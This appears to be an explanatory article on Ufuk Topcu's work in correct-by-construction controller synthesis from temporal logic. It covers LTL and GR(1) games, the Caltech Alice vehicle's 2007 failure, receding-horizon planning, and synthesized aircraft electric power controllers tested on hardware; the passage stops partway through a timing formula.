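# Ufuk Topcu's work on correct-by-construction control from temporal logic

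## What correct-by-construction means and what it assumes

Correct-by-construction control is a way of designing controllers, the logic that chooses the actions of systems such as self-driving cars and aircraft power systems. Many papers call a controller a "control protocol". Engineers state the system's requirements in a formal language, and an algorithm computes a controller together with a proof that the controller meets them. The system's environment is everything that affects it but that the controller cannot control, such as other vehicles or failing components.

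Ufuk Topcu, a professor of aerospace engineering at the University of Texas at Austin, has worked on these methods since he was a postdoc at Caltech. His department profile, UT Austin's *Ufuk Topcu*, lists a 2008 doctorate in mechanical engineering from Berkeley and a post at the University of Pennsylvania before he moved to Texas. He did most of his work in this area with collaborators, building on theory that computer scientists had developed for programs and digital circuits.

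### Testing, verification and synthesis

The usual way to build a controller is to write it by hand and then test it. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023), a monograph Topcu co-wrote, gives the example of the part of a self-driving car that decides whether to stay in lane or enter an intersection. A naive version is a state machine with fewer than five states. After engineers patch it to handle the awkward cases found in testing, it may become three interacting machines with more than 20 states each, which are almost impossible to analyze or debug. Tests also cover only the situations engineers thought to try.

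Verification replaces a sample of tests with a mathematical check. A program called a model checker explores every reachable state of a finite model of the design. It either confirms that all executions satisfy the requirements or returns a counterexample, an execution that violates them. If it finds a counterexample, the engineer repairs the design and runs the check again. Synthesis also starts from a model and requirements, but the controller is left unspecified. It produces either a controller that satisfies the requirements in every execution or evidence that no such controller exists. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) says synthesis is commonly called "correct-by-construction".

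Both approaches need a model and a specification. In the simplest case, the model is a transition system, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each state, the states each action can lead to, and labels that record which basic statements (such as "the light is green") are true in each state. If an action can lead to several states, the environment determines which comes next. A real vehicle has infinitely many possible positions and speeds, so engineers first build a finite abstraction, a model that represents the physical system with finitely many states. The specification is a formal statement of what the system must do and what the designer assumes about its environment.

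### Requirements in temporal logic

Topcu and his co-authors mostly write specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about infinite sequences of states. Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic as a specification language in 1977. LTL adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "implies":

| Formula | Reading | It holds if |
|---|---|---|
| □p | always p | p is true in every state from now on |
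| ◇p | eventually p | p is true now or in some later state |
| ○p | next p | p is true in the next state |
| p U q | p until q | q is true now or later, and p is true in every state before that |

Many practical requirements combine □ (always) and ◇ (eventually). The formula □◇p means that at every moment, p is true then or later, so p is true infinitely often. The formula ◇□p means that from some moment on, p is true forever.

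A small robot example comes from Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray (2010), in *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning*, which appeared in its journal version in 2012. A robot moves on a grid of cells that it shares with a moving obstacle. It must visit cells C1 and C2 infinitely often and must never be in the same cell as the obstacle. The designer assumes that each of the two cells is free infinitely often. In LTL this becomes

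The specification (□◇ C1 is free ∧ □◇ C2 is free) → (□◇ robot in C1 ∧ □◇ robot in C2 ∧ □ robot and obstacle in different cells) requires that, if cells C1 and C2 are each free infinitely often, the robot visits each of them infinitely often and is never in the same cell as the obstacle.

Without the assumption to the left of the arrow, no controller can guarantee the task. The obstacle could drive into C1 and stay there, and the robot would then have to either share the cell with it or stop visiting C1, both of which violate the specification. Under the assumption, the robot can wait for the obstacle to leave, but there is no limit on how long that may take.

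### The game between controller and environment

Synthesis treats the obstacle in this example as hostile, even though it need not be, because a controller that can handle the worst permitted behavior can handle all the others too. The result is a two-player game. At each step the environment makes a move that the model allows, the controller observes the move and responds, and play continues forever. The controller wins if the resulting sequence of states satisfies the specification. A specification is realizable if some controller wins against every allowed environment, and reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of such a controller. *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) set out the problem in this form for LTL. According to *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011), two earlier attempts to generate programs from temporal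 specifications had left out the adversary.

The monograph by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues includes an example of an unprotected left turn that is small enough to solve by hand. An oncoming vehicle passes through cells 0 to 6 in order, and in each step it stays where it is or advances by one cell. The autonomous car drives from cell 7 to 8, then to 4, then to 9, and it may also wait. The car has to reach cell 9 without being in cell 4, where the two paths cross, at the same time as the oncoming vehicle.

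The algorithm works backwards from the goal. It starts with all states in which the car is already in cell 9, then adds every state from which the car can enter that set in one step, whatever the oncoming vehicle does. This adds the states with the car alone in cell 4. The next round adds the states with the car in cell 8 and the oncoming vehicle in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 6, because the oncoming vehicle cannot reach cell 4 from those cells in one step. Another round adds the states with the car in cell 7 and the oncoming vehicle in 0, 1, 5 or 6, after which the set stops growing. For every state in the set, the algorithm has found a move that leads to a state it added earlier. The list of these moves is both the controller and the proof that the car reaches cell 9 from any state in the set.

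The set leaves out the state with the car in cell 7 and the oncoming vehicle in cell 2, because the oncoming vehicle can reach cell 4 in two steps and stay there forever. The model allows play to start in that state, so the specification is unrealizable. The monograph adds the assumption that the oncoming vehicle is in cell 6 infinitely often, which rules out parking in the intersection. Under this assumption, one winning controller waits until the oncoming vehicle has reached cell 5 or 6 before it enters cell 4.

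A negative result is therefore informative. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009), which presents a closely related method for mobile robots developed at about the same time, distinguishes three causes. The requirements may contradict each other, as in "go to region 1 and never leave region 4". The map may make the task impossible, for instance when no path connects two regions. Or the environment may be able to behave in a way that prevents the robot from succeeding, as in the left turn. A stronger assumption about the environment helps only in the last case, and the designer then has to ask whether the real environment will satisfy it. A later survey, *Synthesis for Robots* (Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman, 2018), describes tools that explain why synthesis failed and propose changes to the task, including extra assumptions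 that would make it achievable.

### What synthesis costs

Solving the game for arbitrary LTL formulas is computationally hard. The standard method translates the formula into an automaton that recognizes the sequences satisfying it, which can take exponentially many states in the length of the formula. It then makes the automaton deterministic, which can add a second exponential. A doubly exponential function such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ passes four billion at n = 5. Pnueli and Rosner established this doubly exponential complexity, and according to Bloem and colleagues, their result gave synthesis a reputation as "hopelessly intractable" and discouraged many practitioners from trying it. That reaction may have been too strong. *Synthesis of Trigger Properties* points to verification tools that work well in practice despite far worse theoretical bounds, because the worst case seldom arises.

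Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar found a way around the cost in 2006 by restricting the formulas. Their class, Generalized Reactivity(1) or GR(1), has the form

(□◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇pₘ) → (□◇q₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇qₙ).

The p's are conditions that the environment must make true again and again, and the q's are the system's recurring goals. The definition of each player's allowed moves includes the "never" rules, such as not sharing a cell with the obstacle. The robot with cells C1 and C2 fits this pattern, with two assumptions and two goals. Solving a GR(1) game takes time proportional to m·n·N³, where N is the number of states. In the journal version of this work, Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues give N² instead of N³ because they count symbolic steps, each of which handles a whole set of states at once.

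GR(1) cannot express some requirements, such as that a condition eventually become true and then stay true forever. Kress-Gazit and colleagues, who used the same algorithm in their 2009 paper, reported that most of the robot tasks they met fitted the format directly or after translation. The number of states, N, is a more serious limit. A model with ten variables that take ten values each has up to ten billion states, so an algorithm whose running time is cubic in N can still be far too slow for a realistic road.

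### Conditions on the guarantee

The proof applies only to the model. For the machine itself to behave as specified, five other conditions must hold, and the synthesis algorithm checks none of them.

The model has to match the system. In the abstraction, a car moves from one cell to the next in a single step, but on the road a lower-level controller has to steer it there from any position in the first cell and at any permitted speed. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas give their guarantee only for robots whose low-level controllers can do this for every pair of adjacent regions. Such controllers are readily available for simple dynamics but much harder to build for complicated ones. Refining the abstraction can narrow the gap between model and system, but it adds states.

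Sensing has to be correct. The 2009 robot paper assumes perfect sensors, and the monograph's chapters on basic synthesis assume that the controller can observe the full state at all times. In the left-turn example, a controller that places the oncoming vehicle in cell 5 when it is in cell 3 will cause a collision, even though it follows a strategy that is correct for the state the sensors reported.

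The environment has to satisfy the assumptions made about it. A specification of the form "assumptions imply requirements" is true whenever an assumption is false, so a controller can then satisfy it without meeting the requirements. How much protection remains depends on which assumption fails. Suppose the oncoming vehicle in the left turn breaks down in cell 4. This violates only the recurring assumption, and the car waits forever without hitting the vehicle, because the rules for the car's own moves forbid sharing a cell. If the vehicle instead jumps two cells in one step, it makes a move that is not in the model, and the controller may have no response. In the robot system of Kress-Gazit and colleagues, execution most likely halts in that case.

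A controller can also satisfy its specification by making the assumption fail. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) placed a robot and a moving obstacle in a maze of six cells with a narrow middle passage. The robot had to visit two corners infinitely often, on the assumption that the obstacle would keep visiting the other two. In the strategy produced by slugs, a widely used synthesis tool, the robot waits for the obstacle to move up, drives into one of the obstacle's corners and stays there forever. The obstacle can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption fails and the implication holds, even though the robot doesn't complete its task. They report that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies. To prevent this, they add a requirement that the environment always have some way to fulfill its recurring assumptions. Their algorithm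 has the same asymptotic complexity as ordinary GR(1) synthesis.

The specification also has to match what people want. In the left-turn example, the backward computation counts the car as safe in cell 8 when the oncoming vehicle is in cell 2, because the car can pull out at once and leave cell 4 just as the other vehicle enters it. That maneuver satisfies the formula as well as waiting does, because nobody wrote a rule about safe distances. But adding rules can create conflicts. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas found this when they wrote ten rules for a robot that herds dogs, cats and mice. One rule required the robot to start herding a cat even if a dog appeared at the same moment, another required it to herd the dog, and a third forbade herding both together. The algorithm produced no controller until they changed the rule about cats.

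Official traffic rules can conflict in the same way. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore's driving handbooks, which advise leaving a one-meter gap when passing a parked vehicle and prohibit crossing a solid double white line. If a car is improperly parked in a lane beside such a line, a vehicle behind it must break one of these rules to get past, unless the lane is wide enough for both cars and the gap. Synthesis will expose the conflict during design if the model includes badly parked cars and the specification requires the vehicle to get past them. If the model omits such cars, synthesis may succeed, and the conflict will first appear on the road.

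The monograph addresses this with minimum-violation synthesis, which ranks the rules and searches for the path that breaks the least important ones for the shortest time. In its example, avoiding collisions comes first and staying on the road second. Clearance and lane-keeping share the lowest level, where numerical weights determine the trade-off between them. This makes the Singapore case solvable, but someone has to choose the weights, and there is no theorem for how to weigh a meter of clearance against a crossed line. As presented there, the method also assumes a deterministic system, so it lacks the protection against an unpredictable environment that reactive synthesis offers.

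Finally, the software and hardware have to carry out the logic. Alice, the autonomous vehicle that Caltech built for the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a driving competition run by the US defense research agency, had a module that handled remote emergency-stop commands. A "pause" command should stop the vehicle, and a "run" command should let it resume. The model checker Spin found that an early implementation did not always change state when a command arrived, because it read the current command only at the start of each cycle. If "pause" arrived in the middle of a cycle and "run" followed immediately, the program missed the "pause" and Alice kept driving. The team changed the code to store the commands in a queue and process them one by one. Engineers had written the module's state machine by hand, but a synthesized one that read its inputs the same way would have missed the same command.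 Outputs can also be delayed. In the robot system of Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, an action such as switching on a camera may take effect only when the robot enters its next region, some time after the sensor reading that triggered it.

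## The Caltech urban driving planner

At the qualifying event for the 2007 Urban Challenge, the Caltech team's vehicle, Alice, nearly caused a collision because of a fault the team had never seen in testing. The failure motivated both the doctoral thesis of Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, who worked on Alice, and the driving planner that Wongpiromsarn developed with Topcu and Richard Murray.

### Alice's failure and its diagnosis

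Alice was a modified Ford E350 van that ran about 25 programs on 25 processors. The qualifying event had three test areas, and each vehicle got two attempts at each. *Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, 2010) reports that Alice completed the basic navigation course with minor errors. On the course for intersections and roadblocks, it drove correctly but ran out of time. The remaining area tested left turns into traffic. Ten to twelve human-driven cars circled the outer loop of a figure-eight road network, and Alice had to merge with them and then drive around one half of the figure for 30 minutes. In both attempts, it got stuck at the corner of a sharp turn and stuttered in the middle of the intersection.

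Three components together caused this, though each did its job. The path planner produced a path with a sharp left turn. To protect the steering mechanism, the low-level controller limited the steering rate at low speed. Alice was just pulling away, so it could not follow the curve and drifted off the path. A separate obstacle-avoidance component braked hard whenever the van strayed too far from its path. Braking brought Alice back to low speed, where the steering limit applied again, and the cycle repeated. Thousands of hours of simulation and more than 300 miles of test driving had not exposed the problem because it appeared only under very specific conditions.

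Wongpiromsarn, Sayan Mitra, Murray and Andrew Lamperski made the detailed diagnosis, without Topcu, in *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*. They modeled the van and its steering controller and worked out when the van stays within a fixed distance of its planned path. At regular intervals, the modeled controller computes a steering angle from the van's distance to the path and its heading error, then caps the angle at a multiple of the van's speed. They proved that the distance and the heading error both shrink while the van follows a long enough straight segment, so a long segment can end in a sharper turn than a short one. The proof also requires that the van not brake below a certain speed, and that speed is higher when the planner may use sharper turns. The team had never quantified this trade-off and had, in their words, "inadvertently allowed" sharp turns together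 with low-speed braking.

In simulation, the modeled van finished a sharp left turn in 9.6 seconds when the path met the derived condition. On a path that violated the condition, it stuttered as Alice had, replanned several times, and took 25.7 seconds. Wongpiromsarn concluded that an unfortunate choice of parameters had caused the behavior, not an inherent flaw in the design.

In this analysis, the team verified software that had already been written, and did much of the proof by hand. The analysis covered only a small part of the software. Traffic Planner, the module that decided when Alice should pass, stop or reverse, had a hand-written state machine with 11 states and 25 transitions for ordinary roads alone, and nobody had proved anything about it. Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray set out to generate that kind of logic automatically.

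### Dividing the road into cells

Their method takes as input equations for how the vehicle moves and a specification in GR(1) form. It first builds a finite abstraction, because the game between controller and environment must have finitely many states.

Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray published an early version of the planner in 2009, in *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning for Dynamical Systems*. They first divide the continuous state space into cells so that each basic statement in the specification is either true throughout a cell or false throughout it. If the specification mentions lanes, for example, no cell may cross a lane boundary. For each pair of cells, an algorithm then checks whether the vehicle can get from every point in the first cell to some point in the second within a fixed number of time steps, without passing through a third cell. If it can, the finite model includes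 a transition from the first cell to the second.

Often the vehicle can reach the second cell from only some points in the first, because its control inputs are limited. The algorithm then splits the first cell into two pieces, one with the points from which the search found a way to the second cell and one with the rest. It checks both pieces against all other cells, and stops splitting when a split would create pieces below a minimum volume the designer chose.

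The 2009 version assumes the vehicle moves exactly according to its equations. Wongpiromsarn's thesis adds bounded disturbances, such as an outside push or a small error in the model. A transition then counts as valid only if the controller can complete it under every disturbance within the bounds.

Every transition in the finished model is therefore one that the modeled vehicle can carry out, so a strategy that wins the finite game also works for the equations. But the algorithm may miss some moves the vehicle can make if the algorithm's time limit is too short or its smallest cells are too large. If synthesis fails on the finite model, it might still succeed on a finer one.

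### Chaining short games

A finite model of a road network is usually far too large to solve as one game, because it has to record which cells contain obstacles. But a car at one end of town rarely needs a plan for an obstacle at the other end. Control engineers already used receding horizon control for such cases, which means planning a short way ahead, carrying out the first part of the plan, then planning again from the new state. For ordinary control problems, they knew how to choose the short plans so that the system remained stable. Temporal logic raises different problems, because a car could make a sensible short plan each time and still never arrive, or could end one plan in a position from which every continuation leads to a crash.

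To rule out the first problem, the designer groups the states into sets for each goal. The set W₀ contains the states in which the vehicle has reached the goal, and the sets W₁, W₂ and so on cover all other states. A partial order ranks the sets by closeness to the goal, with W₀ below all the others. A function F maps each set Wⱼ to a closer set F(Wⱼ), which serves as the target of a short plan. On a straight road, Wⱼ can contain all states in which the car is j cells from the end, and F(Wⱼ) can be the set two cells closer.

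The second problem calls for an invariant, written Φ, which is a condition that must be true at the start and end of every short plan and throughout it. It excludes states from which the vehicle could not continue safely. For each set Wⱼ, the short-horizon specification is

(state in Wⱼ ∧ Φ ∧ □a ∧ □◇p₁ ∧ … ∧ □◇pₘ) → (□s ∧ □◇(state in F(Wⱼ)) ∧ □Φ).

Here a stands for the rules that the environment always follows, the p's for the recurring assumptions about it, and s for the safety requirements. The formula means that if the vehicle starts in Wⱼ in a state that satisfies Φ, and the environment behaves as assumed, then the vehicle stays safe, reaches the closer set and always satisfies Φ.

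A designer can find Φ by trial, starting with no restriction and testing whether each short-horizon specification is realizable. If one is not, the synthesis tool returns a starting state from which the environment can defeat the controller. The designer adds a condition to Φ that excludes this state and tests again. The search succeeds when all the short-horizon specifications are realizable. It fails if Φ excludes every state. The designer then has to try different sets or a longer horizon, though the original task may be impossible.

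The central theorem is that if every short-horizon specification is realizable and Φ is true in every permitted starting state, then playing the short games one after another satisfies the full specification. The vehicle starts in some set Wⱼ with Φ true, so the first short strategy applies. That strategy keeps the vehicle safe and brings it to a strictly closer set. Φ is still true on arrival, so the starting condition of the next game holds and the controller can switch strategies. Because there are only finitely many sets, the vehicle must reach W₀ after finitely many switches. The controller then turns to the next goal, which has its own ordering, and after the last goal it begins again with the first. The vehicle therefore visits every goal infinitely often and satisfies the safety requirements throughout.

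Wongpiromsarn recommends the shortest horizon for which the specifications are still realizable. Long horizons produce large strategies, while very short ones may not extend far enough ahead to guarantee anything.

### Goal generator, trajectory planner and continuous controller

*Receding Horizon Control for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2010) turned this into a design with three components, which correspond closely to the modules the Caltech team had written by hand for Alice.

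| Component | Task | Counterpart in Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Goal generator | Finds a sequence of sets that leads to the current goal | Mission Planner |
| Trajectory planner | Solves the short game to the next set and picks the next cell | Traffic Planner and Path Planner |
| Continuous controller | Computes the control inputs that move the vehicle into that cell | Path Follower |

The goal generator works on a small graph whose nodes are the sets. An edge connects two sets if the short-horizon specification for going from one to the other is realizable. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm can search this graph in milliseconds, and the path it finds supplies both the ordering and the function F. The designer must provide the sets and the invariant.

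The trajectory planner starts from the state that the vehicle currently observes, so it needs a strategy only for that state, not for every state in the set. This saves a lot of memory. An algorithm can check whether a game is winnable on whole sets of states at once, but it has to list states one by one to write out a strategy, and the computation usually becomes too large at this second stage.

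### The simulated drives

Wongpiromsarn's thesis first tests the method on a straight two-lane road with obstacles that the vehicle discovers as it drives. The vehicle is a point that can move in any direction, and the abstraction divides each stretch of lane into 121 pieces. For a road 30 cells long, a controller for the whole road could need about 8 × 10²¹ states. With a horizon of two cells, synthesis took about 20 seconds and produced a controller with 2,845 states.

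In the resulting drive, the vehicle avoided all obstacles but stayed close to the line between the lanes whenever its own lane was free. From there it could change lanes in time if an obstacle appeared. The specification required it to stay in its lane, but not near the middle. Adding that rule would have required smaller cells as well as another formula.

The larger example is a network of six two-lane roads and three intersections, divided into 282 cells. The vehicle must visit two marked cells again and again, never share a cell with an obstacle, stay in the right lane unless an obstacle blocks it, and enter an intersection only when it is clear. The specification also makes a number of assumptions about the environment:

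- Obstacles never block a whole road or extend over too many consecutive cells in the middle of it.
- They do not appear directly in front of the vehicle or vanish while it is close to them.
- Each intersection is clear infinitely often, and so are the two marked cells and their neighbors.

The vehicle can detect obstacles up to two cells ahead.

A state of the model records the vehicle's cell, its direction of travel and whether each cell contains an obstacle. With M cells, this gives 2M·2ᴹ states, or about 10⁸⁷ for the whole network. Wongpiromsarn calls a problem of this size practically impossible to solve as a single game. In the receding horizon version, the sets Wⱼ are strips across the width of the road, and the trajectory planner only has to get from one strip to the next. Each of its strategies had fewer than 900 states and took about 1.5 seconds to compute on a MacBook with a 2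 GHz processor. A larger network would add nodes to the goal generator's graph, which is quick to search, but would not increase the size of these short games or the time needed to solve them.

In the first simulation all the assumptions were true, and the vehicle drove correctly despite random-looking pushes of up to a tenth of its maximum control input. Wongpiromsarn then blocked one of the roads completely, which broke the first assumption. The trajectory planner could no longer find the current situation in its strategy, so it reported a failure to the goal generator, which deleted the corresponding edge from its graph and searched for another path. The vehicle made a U-turn and reached its goal by a different road.

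This recovery is better than halting, but the theorem does not cover it because the blocked road violates one of its assumptions. It worked because another route existed and the vehicle was in a safe position when its strategy ran out. Wongpiromsarn leaves open which failures the mechanism can handle correctly in general. The idea came from Alice, whose modules also reported failures upward. The evidence that it worked there also came from simulation and field testing.

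A third run used the same pushes but left them out of the model during synthesis. After the vehicle had moved into the opposite lane to pass some obstacles, the continuous controller computed inputs that should have brought it back to the right lane, but the pushes canceled their effect. The trajectory planner kept repeating the command and the controller kept responding to it, while the vehicle drifted along the wrong side of the road, violating the lane rule.

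### Would it have prevented Alice's failure?

That third run resembles Alice's failure, in which a planner repeatedly commanded a movement that the vehicle could not make. The method could prevent such a failure if the equations include the steering limit. The abstraction algorithm should then find that a slow van approaching a sharp left turn cannot get into the cell around the corner. The finite model would have no transition from the approach to that cell at that speed, so the planner could not choose the turn. It would have to choose a wider one, or synthesis would fail and the engineers would learn of the problem before the race.

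The published examples do not test this, because their vehicle has no heading, steering wheel or minimum turning radius and could easily take the sharp corner that trapped Alice. A model of Alice needs at least position, heading and speed, and each extra dimension multiplies the number of cells. Its equations are also nonlinear, whereas the abstraction algorithm works with linear equations or, in the 2009 version, with equations that are linear within each region. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues wrote that the framework extends directly to nonlinear dynamics and that they had restricted it for computational reasons, but the computation is the hard part for a vehicle like Alice. The engineers would also have had to include the obstacle-avoidance component in the model, since its braking kept the van too slow to turn.

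The road network example also does not fully account for traffic. It assumes that an obstacle near the vehicle can neither vanish nor suddenly appear in front of it, so an obstacle on the road behaves much like a parked car. Alice failed while merging with a stream of moving cars. Even parked cars would break the assumption on an ordinary street, because they sometimes pull out while others are passing them.

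The examples are stronger evidence on computation, since they show that a problem with 10⁸⁷ states can be split into a series of problems that a 2010 laptop solves in seconds, with the guarantee intact. This works only if the problem has a convenient structure. Distance along a road gives an obvious ordering, and a driver can say roughly what a safe intermediate position looks like. Wongpiromsarn expected closeness to a goal to be less obvious in other applications, and left a systematic way of choosing the sets and the invariant to future work. The method is also incomplete, because a controller for the full specification may exist even when no suitable sets or invariant do. When the search for Φ fails, the designer may not be able to tell whether the problem lies in the task or in the decomposition.

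In 2011 Wongpiromsarn, Topcu, Murray, Necmiye Ozay and Huan Xu released the method as TuLiP (Temporal Logic Planning), a Python toolbox that combines the abstraction step with a GR(1) solver. For larger problems, the thesis proposes a coarser model built from whole maneuvers such as passing or reversing, much like Alice's hand-written Traffic Planner, and each maneuver would have its own proof. Topcu and his colleagues also reduced the computation needed by splitting a specification between several controllers, and applied this approach to aircraft electric power.

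## Aircraft electric power controllers and their hardware test

Newer airliners use electricity for jobs that hydraulics or air from the engines used to do, such as braking, de-icing the wings and pressurizing the cabin. Generators supply buses, which distribute power to equipment. Rectifier units convert some of the alternating current (AC) to direct current (DC) for a separate set of buses. High-power switches called contactors connect these parts. When a generator or rectifier unit fails, the controller has to open some contactors and close others so that power reaches the buses by another path.

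Engineers usually design this logic by hand, partly from tables that list which generator should supply each bus. In the doctoral thesis *Design, Specification, and Synthesis of Aircraft Electric Power Systems Control Logic*, Xu (2013) points out that these tables often contradict each other and may not cover every condition. In *Specification and Synthesis of Reactive Protocols for Aircraft Electric Power Distribution*, Xu, Topcu and Murray (2015) instead wrote the requirements in LTL and used TuLiP to compute the controller.

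### The requirements in temporal logic

Their smallest example has two generators, two buses and three contactors. Contactor C1 connects generator G1 to bus B1, C2 connects G2 to B2, and C3 connects the two buses. Below, g₁ means that G1 works, c₁ that C1 is closed, and b₁ that B1 has power.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Disconnect a failed generator | □(¬g₁ → ¬c₁) ∧ □(¬g₂ → ¬c₂) |
| Never join two AC generators | □¬(c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ c₃) |
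| Never leave an essential bus without power for longer than T | □(θ₁ ≤ T) ∧ □(θ₂ ≤ T) |

The second requirement prevents a closed path from connecting two AC generators, which can damage the network if their frequencies or voltages differ. In the third, θ₁ and θ₂ are clocks. LTL can express the order of events but has no unit of time, so Xu and colleagues add a clock variable for each essential bus. It increases by one tick at each step the bus is without power and resets to zero when power returns. For buses that supply flight-critical equipment, T is typically about 50 milliseconds. DC buses must never lose power.

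The specification assumes that at least one generator and one rectifier unit work at all times:

□((g₁ ∨ g₂) ∧ (r₁ ∨ r₂)).

Without this assumption, the environment could switch off every generator, and no controller could meet the specification. Whether the assumption is safe depends on how often components fail. Xu's thesis gives a rectifier unit a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so the probability that two fail together is 4 × 10⁻⁸, but only if their failures are independent. The specification also assumes that contactors and buses never fail and that sensors measure everything perfectly.

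For the small network, the requirements leave few ways to power both buses:

| Working generators | C1 | C2 | C3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 and G2 | closed | closed | open | Each generator supplies its own bus |
| G1 and G2 | closed | open | closed | G1 supplies both buses |
| G1 and G2 | open | closed | closed | G2 supplies both buses |
| G1 only | closed | open | closed | G1 supplies both buses |
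| G2 only | open | closed | closed | G2 supplies both buses |
| Neither | open | open | either | No power; the assumption excludes this case |

Suppose each generator is supplying its own bus when G1 fails. The controller has to open C1 and close C3. If C3 closes before C1 has opened, all three contactors are closed at once, which the second requirement forbids. B1 must therefore lose power briefly, which is why the specification limits how long AC buses can be without power instead of banning interruptions. According to Xu, contactors take 10 to 20 milliseconds to open and 15 to 25 to close. The full switch takes 25 to 45 milliseconds, so a 50-millisecond limit leaves very little time to detect the fault.

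To model these delays, Xu and colleagues distinguish the command to a contactor from its position. The controller chooses the command, and the position belongs to the environment. If k₁ means that the controller has commanded C1 to close, and x₁ is a clock for that contactor, the assumptions about closing are:

- □((k₁ ∧ ¬c₁ ∧ x₁ < Tmin) → ○(¬c₁ and x₁ is one tick higher))
- □((k₁ ∧ ¬c₁ ∧ x₁ ≥ Tmin) → ○(c₁ or x₁ is one tick higher))
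- □(x₁ ≤ Tmax)

The contactor stays open until the minimum time has passed. After that, the environment may close it at any step up to the maximum, so a winning controller handles every delay in the range. Opening works the same way. The rule about failed generators now applies to the command. The specification must also assume that a generator that fails stays off. Otherwise, a generator could fail and recover faster than the contactor can move, and the specification would be unrealizable.

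Adding clocks makes synthesis take much longer and produce many more states. Xu measured this on a network with four generators, four buses and seven contactors, using clocks that count up to five ticks. Without clocks, synthesis took one second and produced 16 states. With three clocks it took 160 seconds and produced 7,180 states, and with four it took 80 minutes and produced 93,386. These are worst-case figures, because Xu added a requirement that prevented the controllers from switching all the buses on and off together. In the original problem, the algorithm produced controllers that did this, which made the extra clocks redundant.

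### One controller or two

The main case study in the 2015 paper has four generators, four AC buses, two rectifier units, two DC buses and ten contactors. Two of the AC buses are essential and may lose power for at most three time steps. Synthesizing a single controller for the whole network took 258 seconds and produced 2,049 states, with a switching delay on only one contactor. In the simulated run, generator G1 fails at step 2, but its contactor does not open until step 4. The adjacent essential bus has no power for three steps, the maximum allowed, and regains power at step 5.

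The alternative is to divide the network and synthesize a controller for each part. Ozay, Topcu and Murray, in *Distributed Power Allocation for Vehicle Management Systems* (2011), worked out when this is sound. Each controlled variable must belong to exactly one controller. Whenever the environment satisfies the overall assumption, it must also satisfy both local assumptions, e₁ and e₂. The two local requirements, s₁ and s₂, must together imply the overall requirement. The parts can also make promises to each other, φ₁ and φ₂, which gives two separate synthesis problems:

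(φ₂ ∧ e₁) → (s₁ ∧ φ₁) and (φ₁ ∧ e₂) → (s₂ ∧ φ₂).

Each part must meet its own guarantee and may assume that the other part meets its guarantee. To rule out the case where both guarantees fail and each failure is excused by the other, the proof uses guarantees that something never happens and goes step by step. Both guarantees hold at the start, and as long as both have held so far, each part can assume that the other's will hold for one more step. At least one controller must also be able to act on values from the previous step, or each could end up waiting for the other to act.

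Xu and colleagues split their network into a left and a right half. The right half operates the contactors between them, and the left half reports whether its generators and rectifier unit work. At first the left half's specification was unrealizable, because both its generators could fail and nothing required the right half to send power. So they required the right half to keep the bus at the boundary powered at all times, and to close the connecting contactor whenever the left half had no working generator.

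To keep that promise, the right half needs its own power supply. The new assumption is that its only rectifier unit and at least one of its two generators always work, whereas the single controller needs only one of the four generators and one of the two rectifier units to work. If both generators on the right fail while one on the left still works, only the single controller's guarantee applies. Strictly, the split breaks the rule that the overall assumption must imply the local ones, so the combined guarantee holds only under the stronger assumption.

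Ozay and colleagues also found that splitting control between two controllers requires more generator capacity than using one. Their example shares power between flight controls, de-icing and the cabin systems, and measures it in coarse units. Generators sized for the peak loads, with no sharing over time, need a total capacity of 11 units. Two controllers reduce this to 8, or to 7 if one guarantees that the aircraft will repeatedly return to a certain altitude. A single controller with all the information reduces it to 6.

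Splitting the network saves less computation than the 258-second figure implies, because that figure includes clocks. Without clocks, synthesis took 10 seconds for the whole network and 5 seconds for each half, so splitting saved hardly any time. But adding one more row of components to the whole network raised its synthesis time to 1,000 seconds, so splitting matters more as networks grow. Local controllers also need less wiring, which saves weight, and a fault in one part need not stop the other.

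### The test on hardware

In *An Aircraft Electric Power Testbed for Validating Automatically Synthesized Reactive Control Protocols* (2013), Rogersten, Xu, Ozay, Topcu and Murray built a small power network to test controllers of this kind. Two batteries with inverters and transformers acted as generators and supplied 24 volts AC, and two rectifier units supplied 2.5 volts DC. Computer-controlled relays took the place of contactors. The team caused faults by unplugging a transformer or flipping a switch. If the controller joined the two AC sources, the short circuit would blow a fuse, which gave a simple check on one of the safety requirements.

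The hardware test covered a single controller with 16 states and a split design with two four-state controllers, one for the AC side and one for the DC side. In the split design, the AC side had to restore power within a time T, and capacitors in the rectifier units had to keep the DC buses powered for longer than T. A repaired generator also had to keep running long enough to recharge the capacitors. Both four-state controllers ran on the same computer and used the same relay board, so only their logic was separate.

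Synthesis for the single controller did not account for time. Its specification required every bus to have power always, as if relays switched instantly, so the proof did not cover how long an interruption would last, and the team had to measure it.

In each cycle the program read four sensors, ran the logic and, if necessary, sent new commands to the relays. A cycle took 303.7 milliseconds on average when the relay settings changed and 187.5 when they did not. Since even the shorter cycle is far longer than 50 milliseconds, the aircraft limit was out of reach, and the team derived a replacement:

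T ≈ max(relay delay) + max(cycle with a change) + ((4 − n)/4) × max(cycle without a change).

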